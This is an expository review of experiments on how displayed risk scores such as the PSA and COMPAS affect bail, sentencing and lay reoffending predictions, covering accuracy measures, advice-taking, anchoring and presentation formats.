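# Experiments on how displayed risk scores change bail and sentencing judgments

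## What judges are shown, and how an experiment measures its effect

A risk score is a number or category, calculated by a formula from a defendant's record and age, that estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again or be convicted of a new crime. Many American courts give judges these scores shortly after an arrest, when a judge decides whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail, and after a conviction, when a judge sets the sentence. Much of the public argument has been about the formulas, especially whether they treat Black and white defendants alike. Green and Chen (2019) objected in *Disparate Interactions* that a score's effect on defendants depends on how the judge reacts to it, since a judge may follow, discount or ignore it. Researchers study that reaction in experiments, mostly by giving people the same kinds of cases with and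 without a score and comparing their judgments.

### Bail and sentencing

A judge usually makes the first decision within a day or two of the defendant's booking into jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual choices. The judge can release the defendant on only a promise to return, which Wisconsin calls a signature bond and Utah calls release on own recognizance. The judge can also add conditions such as monitoring, or set cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. A defendant who cannot raise the money stays in jail, so a high enough bail amounts to detention. Judges can detain only some defendants outright. Thurston County, in Washington State, tells its residents that under the Supreme Court's rule, liberty before trial is the norm and detention is the limited exception.

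Before trial, the defendant has not been found guilty, so the judge has nothing to punish and mostly has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and whether police will arrest them again in the meantime. State law determines how much each risk counts. Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both along with other factors, while Imai and colleagues read New York's statute as limiting judges to the risk of a missed court date. Judges' options also vary by state. *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) covers Illinois, where the Pretrial Fairness Act abolished money bail and severely narrowed eligibility for detention. A judge given the same score would therefore choose among different options in Chicago than in Madison, Wisconsin.

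Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk scores and judges, that sentencing judges ordinarily weigh retribution (what the crime deserves) and deterrence as well as risk. A judge may give a long sentence for a grave crime to someone who will almost certainly never offend again. High risk is also not always a reason for a harsher sentence. The *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), a Michigan guide to pre-sentence reports, links the assessment to needs (changeable circumstances behind reoffending, such as addiction or unemployment) that treatment or services could address. One judge might see a drug problem as a reason for a longer term, while another might see it as a reason for a treatment place.

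### What is on the page

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial instrument, in 2013. It is based on data from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). It uses nine facts from existing records, excludes race and gender, and requires no interview. Its weights appear to come from an ordinary logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss it under the heading of AI. The scores are simple enough to work out by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports the tool, forbids this in its *PSA Requirements* (2022) because people make mistakes.

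The table below scores an invented defendant with the point values in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). He is 21, and police have arrested him for shoplifting while an earlier charge is pending. A dash means the fact isn't used in that column's score.

| Fact in the record | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 21 | – | 2 | – |
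| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
| No earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **What the judge sees** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

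If the same man were 23, he would lose the two points for age, and his new-arrest score would drop to 4. The current charge counts only toward the violence flag, which appears at four points. If police had arrested him for assault instead, he would have received the flag, but both scores on the six-point scales would have stayed the same. A person with no record who faces a very serious violent charge can therefore score very low. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* discusses this case for the officials who write local rules.

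Most defendants appear in court and avoid new arrests even when their risk scores are fairly high. In the New Mexico felony cases that Severson and colleagues followed, 63.3% of defendants with a missed-court score of 4 appeared as required. Of those with a new-arrest score of 5, 66.0% had no new arrests or charges, as did 59.6% of those with a score of 6, the top of the scale.

Judges usually see more than the scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial, the judge received a printout with the three PSA results, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation. The recommendation came from a local table called the Decision Making Framework, which combined the scores with other considerations. For the analysis, the researchers classified each recommendation as signature bond or cash bond. The judge also had a police officer's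 sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defense lawyer described the person's job and family, or the prosecutor added details about the arrest. Such a trial measures the effect of the whole printout and cannot separate the effect of the PSA results from the effect of the recommendation.

The advice has changed since those early courts adopted the tool. In 2018 the PSA's owners replaced the framework with a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches scores to levels of supervision for people the judge has already decided to release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises courts to drop recommendations of detention or cash bail, and to keep red and orange off the grid because those colors can raise needless concern. The organization's *Promoting Success* also recommends showing scores as a likelihood of success.

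Counties follow this unevenly. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* labels the highest new-arrest score "70% Likely Arrest-Free". A matrix from the City of New Orleans sorts people into "risk levels" and moves anyone with a violence flag up one level. Multnomah County, Oregon, leaves the flag off the judge's report, according to Lovins and Magnuson's *Validating the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Multnomah County* (2026). Two judges who have both seen the PSA may therefore have seen quite different pages, and the Dane County trial, which assigned cases from 2017 to 2019, tested an older version.

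COMPAS, a commercial product of the company Northpointe (now Equivant), uses more information about a person. The R Street Institute (2023) lists criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, and living situation among its inputs, though the specifics are undisclosed. A sample results page, Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, has bars running from 1 to 10 for violence, recidivism, failure to appear and non-compliance in the community, along with a profile of needs. The bars show deciles, which rank a person against a comparison group, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of the outcome. For failure to appear, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

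### Predicting, and deciding

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that public debate tends to conflate: how well the score predicts, how well people predict without it, and what people do after seeing it.

Whether a risk score predicts better than chance is the easiest question to study, since it takes only old scores and later records. Lovins and Magnuson did this for 7,077 people in Multnomah County, and they state that such a study evaluates the tool and leaves open whether the system's responses helped or harmed anyone. Even if the score predicts better than chance, judges may predict better than the score, because they learn things that no database holds, such as a sign of remorse. They may also predict worse, if fatigue or a defendant's manner sways them. A score that predicts better than the judge still won't improve decisions if the judge disregards it, or follows it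 where it is wrong and departs from it where it is right.

A judge's decision also depends on more than a forecast. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and still disagree about jail, because they differ over how many people who would have come back they are willing to hold to prevent one absence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of that threshold as a matter of values, which no data can settle. An experiment that records only percentages therefore cannot show whether anyone would have gone to jail. Court records contain the decision but not the forecast behind it, and at sentencing a harsh decision may reflect no forecast at all.

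### The measures

The usual measure of how well a score predicts is the area under the curve, or AUC. Lovins and Magnuson define it as the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. In Multnomah County the PSA's AUC was 0.633 for missed court dates and 0.658 for new arrests, and in New Mexico Severson and colleagues found 0.713 and 0.678. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. These tools predict better than chance but far from perfectly. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool that overstated everyone's risk by ten points would have the same AUC as one that got the levels right.

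Using a cutoff to classify people as risky or safe can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a person classified as risky who would not have offended or missed court if released. A false negative is a person classified as safe who does offend or miss court after release. Multnomah County's violence flag illustrates both errors when the outcome is rare. It marked 485 of 7,077 people, and 10.1% of them had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8% of everyone else. Those percentages imply about 436 false positives, 49 correct warnings and 382 false negatives. Flagging nobody would have been correct for about 94% of people, compared with about 88% for the flag, which is why researchers distrust raw accuracy. The flag's AUC was 0.524.

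The false positive *rate* is the share of people with no violent arrest who were flagged. For this flag it was under 7%, although nine in ten of the people flagged had no violent arrest.

Experiments that ask for a percentage can grade each answer more finely. Green and Chen used the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% earns a reward of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it is 1. A participant who believes the chance is 30% can therefore expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 from answering 30%, but only 0.70 from answering 0%. Green and Chen tied participants' bonuses to this reward because it is highest on average when participants report what they believe. Answering 50% every time earns 0.75, and since 29.8% of the released defendants in their data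 committed a violation, answering 30% every time would earn about 0.79. Because even these simple strategies score so close together, differences between groups of participants look small even when they matter.

The last measure, influence, captures how far people move toward the score:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate for a defendant among people who did not see the score, t is the average among people who did, and r is the score itself. If c is 40%, t is 50% and r is 60%, the average estimate has moved halfway to the score, so influence is 0.5. Influence is 0 if people ignore the score and 1 if they adopt it fully. The ratio becomes unstable when c and r are nearly equal, so Green and Chen left out the 112 of their 500 defendants for whom the gap was under five percentage points. Researchers can also compute influence separately for Black and white defendants.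 Influence is also 1 when people fully adopt a mistaken score, so high influence is not in itself an improvement.

### Four kinds of study

In a lay prediction task, members of the public recruited online estimate the risk of real past defendants whose later conduct the researchers already know. The researchers have almost complete control over the experiment. Green and Chen, for example, presented the same 500 defendants to people with and without the score. The task is less realistic than a court decision because the participants are not judges and their estimates don't affect whether anyone goes to jail. They also read a short profile of relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find those facts in police reports and victims' statements.

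A vignette experiment uses written cases whose details the researchers vary at random. Its great advantage is that practicing judges will take part and make the actual decision, such as whether to grant bail or how many months in prison to impose. The researchers can change a single word and attribute any difference in the decisions to it. But invented defendants have no later behavior to check, so no one can tell whether the score made the judges more accurate. The judges also know that the cases are fictional.

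Randomized trials in working courts involve real defendants and real consequences. In Dane County, court staff gave the judge the PSA printout when the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it otherwise. This makes the two groups of cases comparable, as in a laboratory experiment, but the trial takes years and tests one version of one tool in one place. Accuracy is also harder to assess than in a laboratory, because researchers can see how people behave on release only if a judge released them. This is known as the selective labels problem.

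Before-and-after comparisons use the records of courts that adopted a score. They cover the most cases under the most ordinary conditions, but they have the weakest control because courts seldom change one thing at a time. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research itself credits better outcomes to the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements". The length of the follow-up also matters, as a different kind of reform in Illinois shows. In the first year after the state abolished money bail, average jail populations fell by 14% in urban counties and 25% in rural ones. Olson and colleagues found that the numbers had rebounded considerably by July 2025, so an evaluator who stopped after twelve months would have reported a much larger effect.

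## Whether a score makes lay people better at predicting reoffending

A score can improve people's predictions only if it predicts better than they do or makes different mistakes. Researchers therefore began by measuring how well people predict reoffending without a score.

### Predicting from a few facts

Dressel and Farid ran the best-known test in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They picked 1,000 defendants at random from a file of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida, all of whom had COMPAS scores, and wrote a short description of each one's age, sex, current charge and past record. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. Each worker read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right.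 Workers earned $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65% right.

The average worker was right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65% of the time. Since 48% of the defendants reoffended, a worker who always answered "no" would have scored 52%. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that individual workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. When Dressel and Farid took a majority vote among the 20 workers who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%. Telling a second group of workers the defendant's race made almost no difference to that figure.

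Newspapers mostly reported the majority vote. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) set the crowd's 67% beside 65.2% for COMPAS, and noted that the workers had seven facts about each person while COMPAS had 137. Both comparisons flatter the workers. A defendant appears before one judge, not 20, and the individual workers did significantly worse than COMPAS, as Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, pointed out in September 2018. They added that few of the changeable circumstances COMPAS records, such as work or drug use, count toward its overall risk score. (Several of them had spent their careers developing such instruments, though they had no ties to COMPAS.)

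Courts use scores to sort people into several levels of risk, so it matters whether about 70 in 100 people given a 70% chance of reoffending actually reoffend. To test this, Bansak treated the share of the 20 workers who answered "yes" as the crowd's estimate for each defendant and compared these estimates with the outcomes. The crowd was overconfident, with too many estimates near 0% or 100%. A simple logistic regression using the same seven facts gave more reliable probabilities.

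### Why a second experiment came out differently

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the 2018 design had made the task unusually easy for people. The workers could learn from their mistakes after every case, they read only facts that help to predict reoffending, and the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend) was close to half. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions with 645 Mechanical Turk workers, who each estimated the probability of reoffending for 50 people.

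They used four sets of cases. Two came from Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants, one with any new arrest as the outcome (a base rate of 48%) and one with only violent arrests (11%). The other two covered people on probation or under other correctional supervision, with base rates of 29% and 9%. Those people had scores from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which assesses employment, companions and substance use as well as criminal history.

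The 2018 result held up on the original task, where workers who received feedback were right 64% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. COMPAS did better at predicting violent arrests, with 89% accuracy against 83% for workers with feedback and 60% for those without it. But predicting no violent arrest for every defendant would also have been right 89% of the time. Workers without feedback overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate explicitly and repeatedly. Those who received feedback gradually learned to predict fewer new offenses.

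Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the workers' accuracy in 2018 was probably an artefact of the feedback. The figures only partly support this. Accuracy on the original defendants was 64% with feedback and 62% without it. Feedback made a large difference where reoffending was rare, because a habit of predicting reoffending too often produces the most errors there. Nearly half of the 2018 defendants reoffended, so that habit would have produced fewer errors among them even without feedback.

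Extra information improved a regression model's predictions but not the workers'. In the two LSI-R sets, some workers read a short description of each person and others read a longer one with a sentence on each of ten risk factors. Workers did about as well with either. To compare them with the formulas, Lin and colleagues ranked people from riskiest to safest and calculated what share of those who reoffended were in the riskier half, which would be 50% if the ranking were random. In the set where 9% of people reoffended, the share was 58% for workers who had read the long descriptions, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the regression model. In the set where 29% reoffended, the figures were closer together, at 57%, 62% and 66%.

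Scientific American reported in February 2020 that the earlier study's researchers contested these results. Older research mostly favors formulas for predicting crime and other outcomes. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 studies that found formulas clearly superior at predicting violence and other crime, along with several studies in which formulas outperformed judges and correctional officers. But *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites a review of 136 studies of health and behavior in which formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, yet people did about as well as formulas in the three recidivism studies that tracked accuracy. The evidence suggests that people can match a formula when a few facts provide most of the useful information and reoffending is common, but do worse when they must weigh more information or when few people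 reoffend, both of which are common in court.

### Adding the score

People who predict less accurately than a score could match it by copying its predictions. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) tested how much people do this. They used Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, to recruit 103 Americans whose profiles mentioned jury service. Each participant judged 50 of Dressel and Farid's defendants, 24 of whom had reoffended. For each defendant, participants read a description and predicted whether the defendant would commit a crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction and answered again.

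The program was a regression model the researchers trained on the Broward County data, because the COMPAS formula is undisclosed. They told participants that the program was right for 68% of defendants. Participants were right 60.2% of the time before seeing its prediction and 61.6% afterwards. They changed 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%), 340 of them to agree with the program. The gain of 1.4 percentage points implies that roughly 230 changes corrected a mistake and 160 introduced one.

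Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also concluded that people follow advice more readily when it is reassuring, but their experiment gives little reason to think so once the number of opportunities to follow each kind of advice is taken into account. They based the conclusion on 260 changes toward "will not reoffend" and only 130 in the other direction. Reassuring advice, however, contradicted participants' first answers 1,149 times, whereas a prediction of reoffending contradicted them 309 times. After the advice, disagreements had fallen by 18% where it was reassuring and by 26% where it predicted reoffending.

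In a second study, 100 new participants learned after each case what the defendant had actually done. This gave them far more opportunity to assess the program than any judge has, yet they followed it no more often. Whether the program was mostly right or mostly wrong in the early cases made no difference either. These results differ from those of Lin and colleagues less than they seem to, because feedback in that work helped most where people were overestimating a rare outcome, and here almost half the defendants had reoffended.

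A third study offered another 100 people bonuses under five different rules. The table compares them with the participants in the first study, who received a flat fee. All figures are for answers given after the advice.

| Payment rule | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 61.6% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Bonus for correct answers | 59.6% | 40.3% | 40.4% |
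| Same bonus, large penalty for false positives | 61.1% | 30.2% | 48.3% |
| Same bonus, large penalty for false negatives | 58.4% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Bonus for following advice, small penalty for departing wrongly | 61.3% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| Bonus for following advice, large penalty for departing wrongly | 64.5% | 29.6% | 41.8% |

Paying for correct answers did not make people more accurate or more likely to take the program's advice. Penalizing one kind of mistake more than the other changed which mistakes people made but did not reduce the total. Only paying people to agree with the program made them follow it more, roughly doubling the share of answers they changed. Under the strictest version of this rule, their accuracy reached 64.5%, below the program's 68%. Only 20 participants worked under each payment rule, so differences of two or three percentage points in accuracy may be due to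 chance.

Yes-or-no answers may also understate the effect of the advice. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked Mechanical Turk workers for both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction. The cases came from a sample of 3,523 people sentenced in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom had a new arrest within three years. After seeing a statistical tool's estimate, workers moved their percentages substantially toward it but seldom changed their yes-or-no answers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in their participants' confidence, which rose when the program agreed with them and fell when it did not. The 7.6% figure measures only how often participants changed their answers after seeing the advice, so it probably misses some whose views shifted but whose answers stayed the same.

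Fogliato and colleagues found that workers often predicted a new arrest for people they had given well below a 50% chance of one. Collecting percentages and counting everything above 50% as a "yes", as Lin and colleagues did, can therefore produce a different accuracy figure from asking participants directly whether someone will be arrested again.

The other lay experiments also suggest that seeing a score improves accuracy. In Green and Chen's first experiment, people who saw the score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the score alone. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarizes that work and a larger follow-up. It reports that showing the score raised accuracy in almost every case, across decisions on pretrial release and loan applications and across six ways of presenting the score.

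In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 84 people in Japan judge 50 Broward County defendants with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right about exactly 35 of the 50, and a language model, GPT-4o, wrote a short explanation for each prediction. As in the 2019 experiment, participants answered before and after seeing the advice. Their first answers were right 64% of the time across this task and two others.

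When participants predicting reoffending disagreed with a single AI adviser, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. People guessing strangers' incomes in the same experiment switched more than half the time. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the difference to the stakes of predicting reoffending, which they had reminded participants about. One participant wrote that they could not let the AI take responsibility. Using three or five advisers instead of one did not significantly change how accurately participants predicted reoffending.

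### Can aided people beat the score?

Improving on one's own guesses is a lower standard than improving on the score. Suppose that both the person and the score give yes-or-no predictions. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The gap in accuracy therefore depends entirely on the disagreements:

aided accuracy − score's accuracy = d × (2q − 1)

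Here d is the share of cases in which a person's final answer differs from the score's prediction, and q is the share of those answers that are right. Someone who always copies the score has a d of 0 and is as accurate as the score. A person is more accurate than the score only if q is above one half.

There is plenty of room for a score to improve lay people's predictions. In a 2018 Dartmouth study, the majority vote of lay participants agreed with COMPAS on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants, so exactly one of them was right about the other 30.8%. Given their accuracy figures, both were right about 50.7% of defendants and both were wrong about 18.5%. Someone who always knew which one to believe would have been right about 81.5%, far above either.

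The participants in 2019 fell far short of that. After seeing the advice, they still departed from it in 22.7% of answers, and their accuracy of 61.6%, against the program's 68%, implies that only about 36% of those departures were right. Before seeing the advice, they had differed from it in 28.3% of answers, and the same calculation gives about 36%. They dropped some of their disagreements, but were apparently no more likely to drop the wrong ones than the right ones.

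Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were somewhat more selective. When they disagreed with a single adviser, they switched to its answer 36% of the time if the adviser was right and 27% of the time if it was wrong. Their final answers in these cases were still right only 49% of the time. They would have done better by always following an adviser who was more accurate overall than they were, because such an adviser must be right in more than half of the disagreements.

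Fogliato and colleagues found that workers aided by the tool did worse than the tool itself on every measure in the study, and that few individuals beat it. Green and Chen's explanation is that their participants could not consistently judge the quality of their own predictions or the tool's. In all but one condition, participants relied on the tool just as much when it performed badly as when it performed well.

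In the reoffending experiments that compare aided lay people with the score itself, the lay people as a group have been less accurate. The nearest exception is on the income task, where Tsuchiya and Baba's participants averaged 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three, while each adviser on its own scored 70%. The first result is practically a tie, and the second may reflect the pooling of three advisers, since a simple majority vote among them could also have exceeded 70%.

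### Online workers and judges

These experiments may not show how judges would perform, because online participants earn only a few dollars and have no training, no responsibility for the outcome and little reason to spend long on each case. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the median time per case was 10 seconds, much shorter than a hearing. More care would not necessarily have helped much, since even people who take such a task seriously can score poorly on it.

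Some of the differences favor the online workers, however, who don't have to pick the relevant facts out of a case file as a judge does. Holsinger and colleagues argue that much of the accuracy of Dressel and Farid's workers came from the short descriptions, because a checklist of relevant factors is known to improve human prediction. Lin and colleagues concede the same about their own longer descriptions, which contained nothing irrelevant. Judges also rarely learn what happened to the people they released or sentenced. So lay people's unaided scores could easily be higher than a judge's in court, though they could also be lower if judges pick up useful signs that aren't recorded in a database.

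Evidence suggests that judges share these weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with a statistical model's predictions. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They tended to be too lenient with people facing minor current charges and too severe with people facing serious ones. Rambachan (2024), using the same data, estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, but this estimate doesn't establish how well the rest predicted.

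Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) gave professionals and members of the public the same task in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Participants predicted whether someone leaving prison would return within two years because of a new crime. They could then revise their prediction after seeing one from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, an instrument that the Justice Department of Catalonia uses for people in prison. The researchers recruited some participants through a crowdsourcing platform and sought out others for their background. In the published version, Portela and colleagues report that the instrument improved the revised predictions of every group and that professionals generally did better than the others.

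*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which also concerns RisCanvi, cites this work for a stronger claim, that assessments are most accurate when they follow a structure and trained professionals can overrule the model. To establish that, professionals would have to predict more accurately than the instrument, which requires them to be right more often than wrong when they depart from it. It is not enough that they improve on their own first answers or outperform the public.

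Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend the use of lay people on principle. They argue that judges come from different courts, have different experience with scores and hold different attitudes to jail, and that these differences could be mistaken for effects of the advice. This argument is not very strong, because random assignment would spread such differences across the groups, and in their own first study they compared each participant's second answer with that person's first. Recruiting enough judges is difficult in practice, but that does not make lay people the better subjects.

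The experiments are easier to defend on narrower grounds, as a test of the single step in which a person who has already formed an estimate sees a score and decides how to use it. Green and Chen say that Mechanical Turk experiments "are no substitute for in situ evaluations" but are useful for diagnosing problems that could arise in practice. If people with nothing else to attend to cannot tell when a score is wrong, a court should at least check whether its judges can.

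The defense does not apply to the sentencing decision itself. Fogliato and colleagues also analyzed real sentencing decisions and found that they depended on the gravity of the crime as well as the likelihood of a new arrest. Lay participants had no reason to weigh gravity in that way, because the researchers asked them only for a prediction.

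## Changing when and how the score is shown

Lay people who see a risk score still predict less accurately than the score alone, because when they depart from it, they are wrong too often. Some researchers have therefore tested whether people use the same score better when it is presented differently.

### Five ways of showing one score

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared five ways of presenting a risk score with a condition that had no score. The study randomly assigned 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers to the six conditions. Each worker read descriptions of 40 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each one had missed court or been arrested again. The workers answered in steps of ten percentage points and earned a bonus based on the Brier reward. The score came from a statistical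 model with an AUC of 0.66, which used five facts about the defendant's age, charge and record. The descriptions included the same five facts, plus race and gender. Another 732 workers did a parallel task with loan applicants.

The table gives the results for defendants. "Similar" means the difference from the plain score was not statistically significant. The last column shows whether workers relied on the score more or less when its prediction was better.

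| Format | What workers saw | Average reward | Reliance where the score did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | The description | 0.750 | – |
| Plain score | The description and the score | 0.774 | Less |
| Default | The same, with the score already filled in as the answer | Similar to plain score | No difference |
| Estimate first | The description, then the score and a chance to revise | 0.782 | No difference |
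| Explanation | The score and the facts that pushed it up or down | Similar to plain score | Less |
| Feedback | The score, then the real outcome after each answer | 0.751 | Less |

The model's own predictions scored 0.803. Showing workers the plain score therefore closed 46% of the gap between unaided workers and the model. Having them estimate first closed 60%, and giving them feedback closed 1%. The ranking was nearly the same for loans. Green and Chen calculated that estimating first helped about as much as a 0.9% improvement in the model's performance would have, while feedback hurt about as much as a 2.5% decline.

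When workers made an estimate before seeing a case's score, most of the benefit was already present in that first estimate. First estimates earned 0.772, against 0.750 for workers who never saw a score, and revising them after seeing the score raised this only to 0.782. The first estimates also improved over the 40 cases. Green and Chen infer that the scores on earlier cases had trained people to predict better on later ones. If they are right, practice sessions could provide some of the benefit of scores without showing one in every hearing.

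Feedback did badly because workers overreacted to it. On the first case, 43% of their answers matched the score exactly, but after they learned one outcome, the rate fell to an average of 26%, and answers of 0% became almost twice as common. A defendant either commits a violation or does not, so a sensible estimate of 30% never looks quite right once the outcome is known. Many workers apparently started to guess the outcome instead of estimating its chance, which the Brier reward penalizes. Lin and colleagues, who found that feedback helped, graded their workers on whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 50%, so moving from 20% to 0% would not have changed those workers' grades.

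None of the formats enabled people to judge how reliable the score was. More confident workers did not predict better in any format. Workers' ratings of the model's accuracy also did not match how well it had done on their 40 cases. Among those who estimated first, people who had seen the model do better rated it lower. Explanations led people to rely more on the better predictions for loans, but had the opposite effect for defendants.

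This was a hard test, though. Only the feedback group learned any outcomes, so the other workers had little chance to find out whether the model was predicting well. The workers also had almost no information beyond what the model used. A judge who has read the police account and heard about a defendant's new job has more to go on when deciding whether to depart from a score. The experiment is therefore better evidence that changing the format can't give people the ability to tell when a score should be overridden than that judges lack this ability.

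Format made a larger difference to racial fairness. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence under the plain format was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap was just as large with feedback, but only 0.07 when workers estimated first. The 0.07 is not quite comparable with the other gaps, because Green and Chen measured influence relative to each worker's own first answer in the estimate-first group and relative to the no-score group's average in the others.

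Their second measure avoids this problem by comparing how far workers' final answers were above or below the score for defendants of each race. With the plain score, answers were 2.3 percentage points higher, relative to the score, for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 4.1 points with feedback and 0.6 points when workers estimated first. The difference was also significant, and in the same direction, with the default and explanation formats.

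### Whether people anchor on the score

One argument for asking people to make their own estimate before they see the score is that this should protect them from anchoring, in which a number seen early pulls a later estimate toward it. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges rolled a pair of loaded dice before choosing a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave an average of five months, and those who rolled a high one gave eight. If a risk score works the same way, it could affect a judge's decision more than the information in it justifies.

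In 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo tested for anchoring by altering COMPAS scores. Mechanical Turk workers rated the risk of 40 Broward County defendants after seeing scores that had been either lowered or raised by three points, within the limits of a 0-to-10 scale. The average rating was 3.88 among workers who saw lowered scores and 5.96 among those who saw raised scores. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so the difference in ratings was at least a third of the difference in scores. Using their own measure, averaged over the defendants, Vaccaro and Waldo estimated this proportion at 57%.

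They interpret this as anchoring. But the workers had been told that they were looking at COMPAS scores, and a reasonable person would give some weight to a score from a real instrument, unlike a roll of the dice. The experiment shows that an error in the score carries over into people's own ratings, which is worrying if courts count on judges to catch such errors, but it cannot show whether the cause is an irrational pull or ordinary trust in advice.

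In a companion experiment with unaltered scores, 225 workers predicted whether the same 40 defendants would reoffend. Those who saw no score were right 54.2% of the time and those who saw one 51.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. COMPAS was right 65% of the time. The two experiments' results are compatible if the scores shifted people's ratings without correcting many of their yes-or-no predictions.

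Researchers can test anchoring more cleanly by keeping the score accurate and changing only when people see it. Fogliato and colleagues ran such a test in 2021 with 531 Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged 40 people sentenced in Pennsylvania. In the first 14 cases, the workers saw no score and learned the outcome after each answer. In the next 25, 260 of the workers saw the tool's percentage with the description. The other 271 first gave their own percentage and predicted whether the person would be arrested again, then saw the tool's percentage and could revise both answers.

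If people anchor, those who saw the score first should have stayed closer to it. They ended up further away. Their estimates differed from the tool's by 16.1 percentage points on average, compared with 13.3 points for the revised estimates of the workers who had answered first. (Before revision, the difference in that group was 18.8 points.)

The order changed little else. In both groups, 65.4% of the yes-or-no predictions matched the tool's, and accuracy was 57.4% for workers who saw the score first and 57.6% for those who answered before seeing it. False positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly. When every worker judged a final case with the score shown from the start, the two groups gave similar answers, so workers had apparently not formed a lasting habit from the earlier order.

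Answering before seeing the score changed how much people thought the tool influenced them. Workers who answered first said they had revised their percentages because of the tool in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for workers who saw the score at once. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down an estimate makes people more aware of the tool's effect on them. A simpler explanation may be that asking for a second answer invites people to change the first one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

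The two experiments' results seem to conflict slightly on whether estimating first improves accuracy. In Green and Chen's experiment, the advantage of estimating first over seeing the plain score was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a p-value of 0.041. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues had set their threshold at 0.1%, so they would not have counted such a result as significant. Their workers had also practiced on 14 cases with known outcomes, and both groups may have learned from this what Green and Chen's workers learned from the scores.

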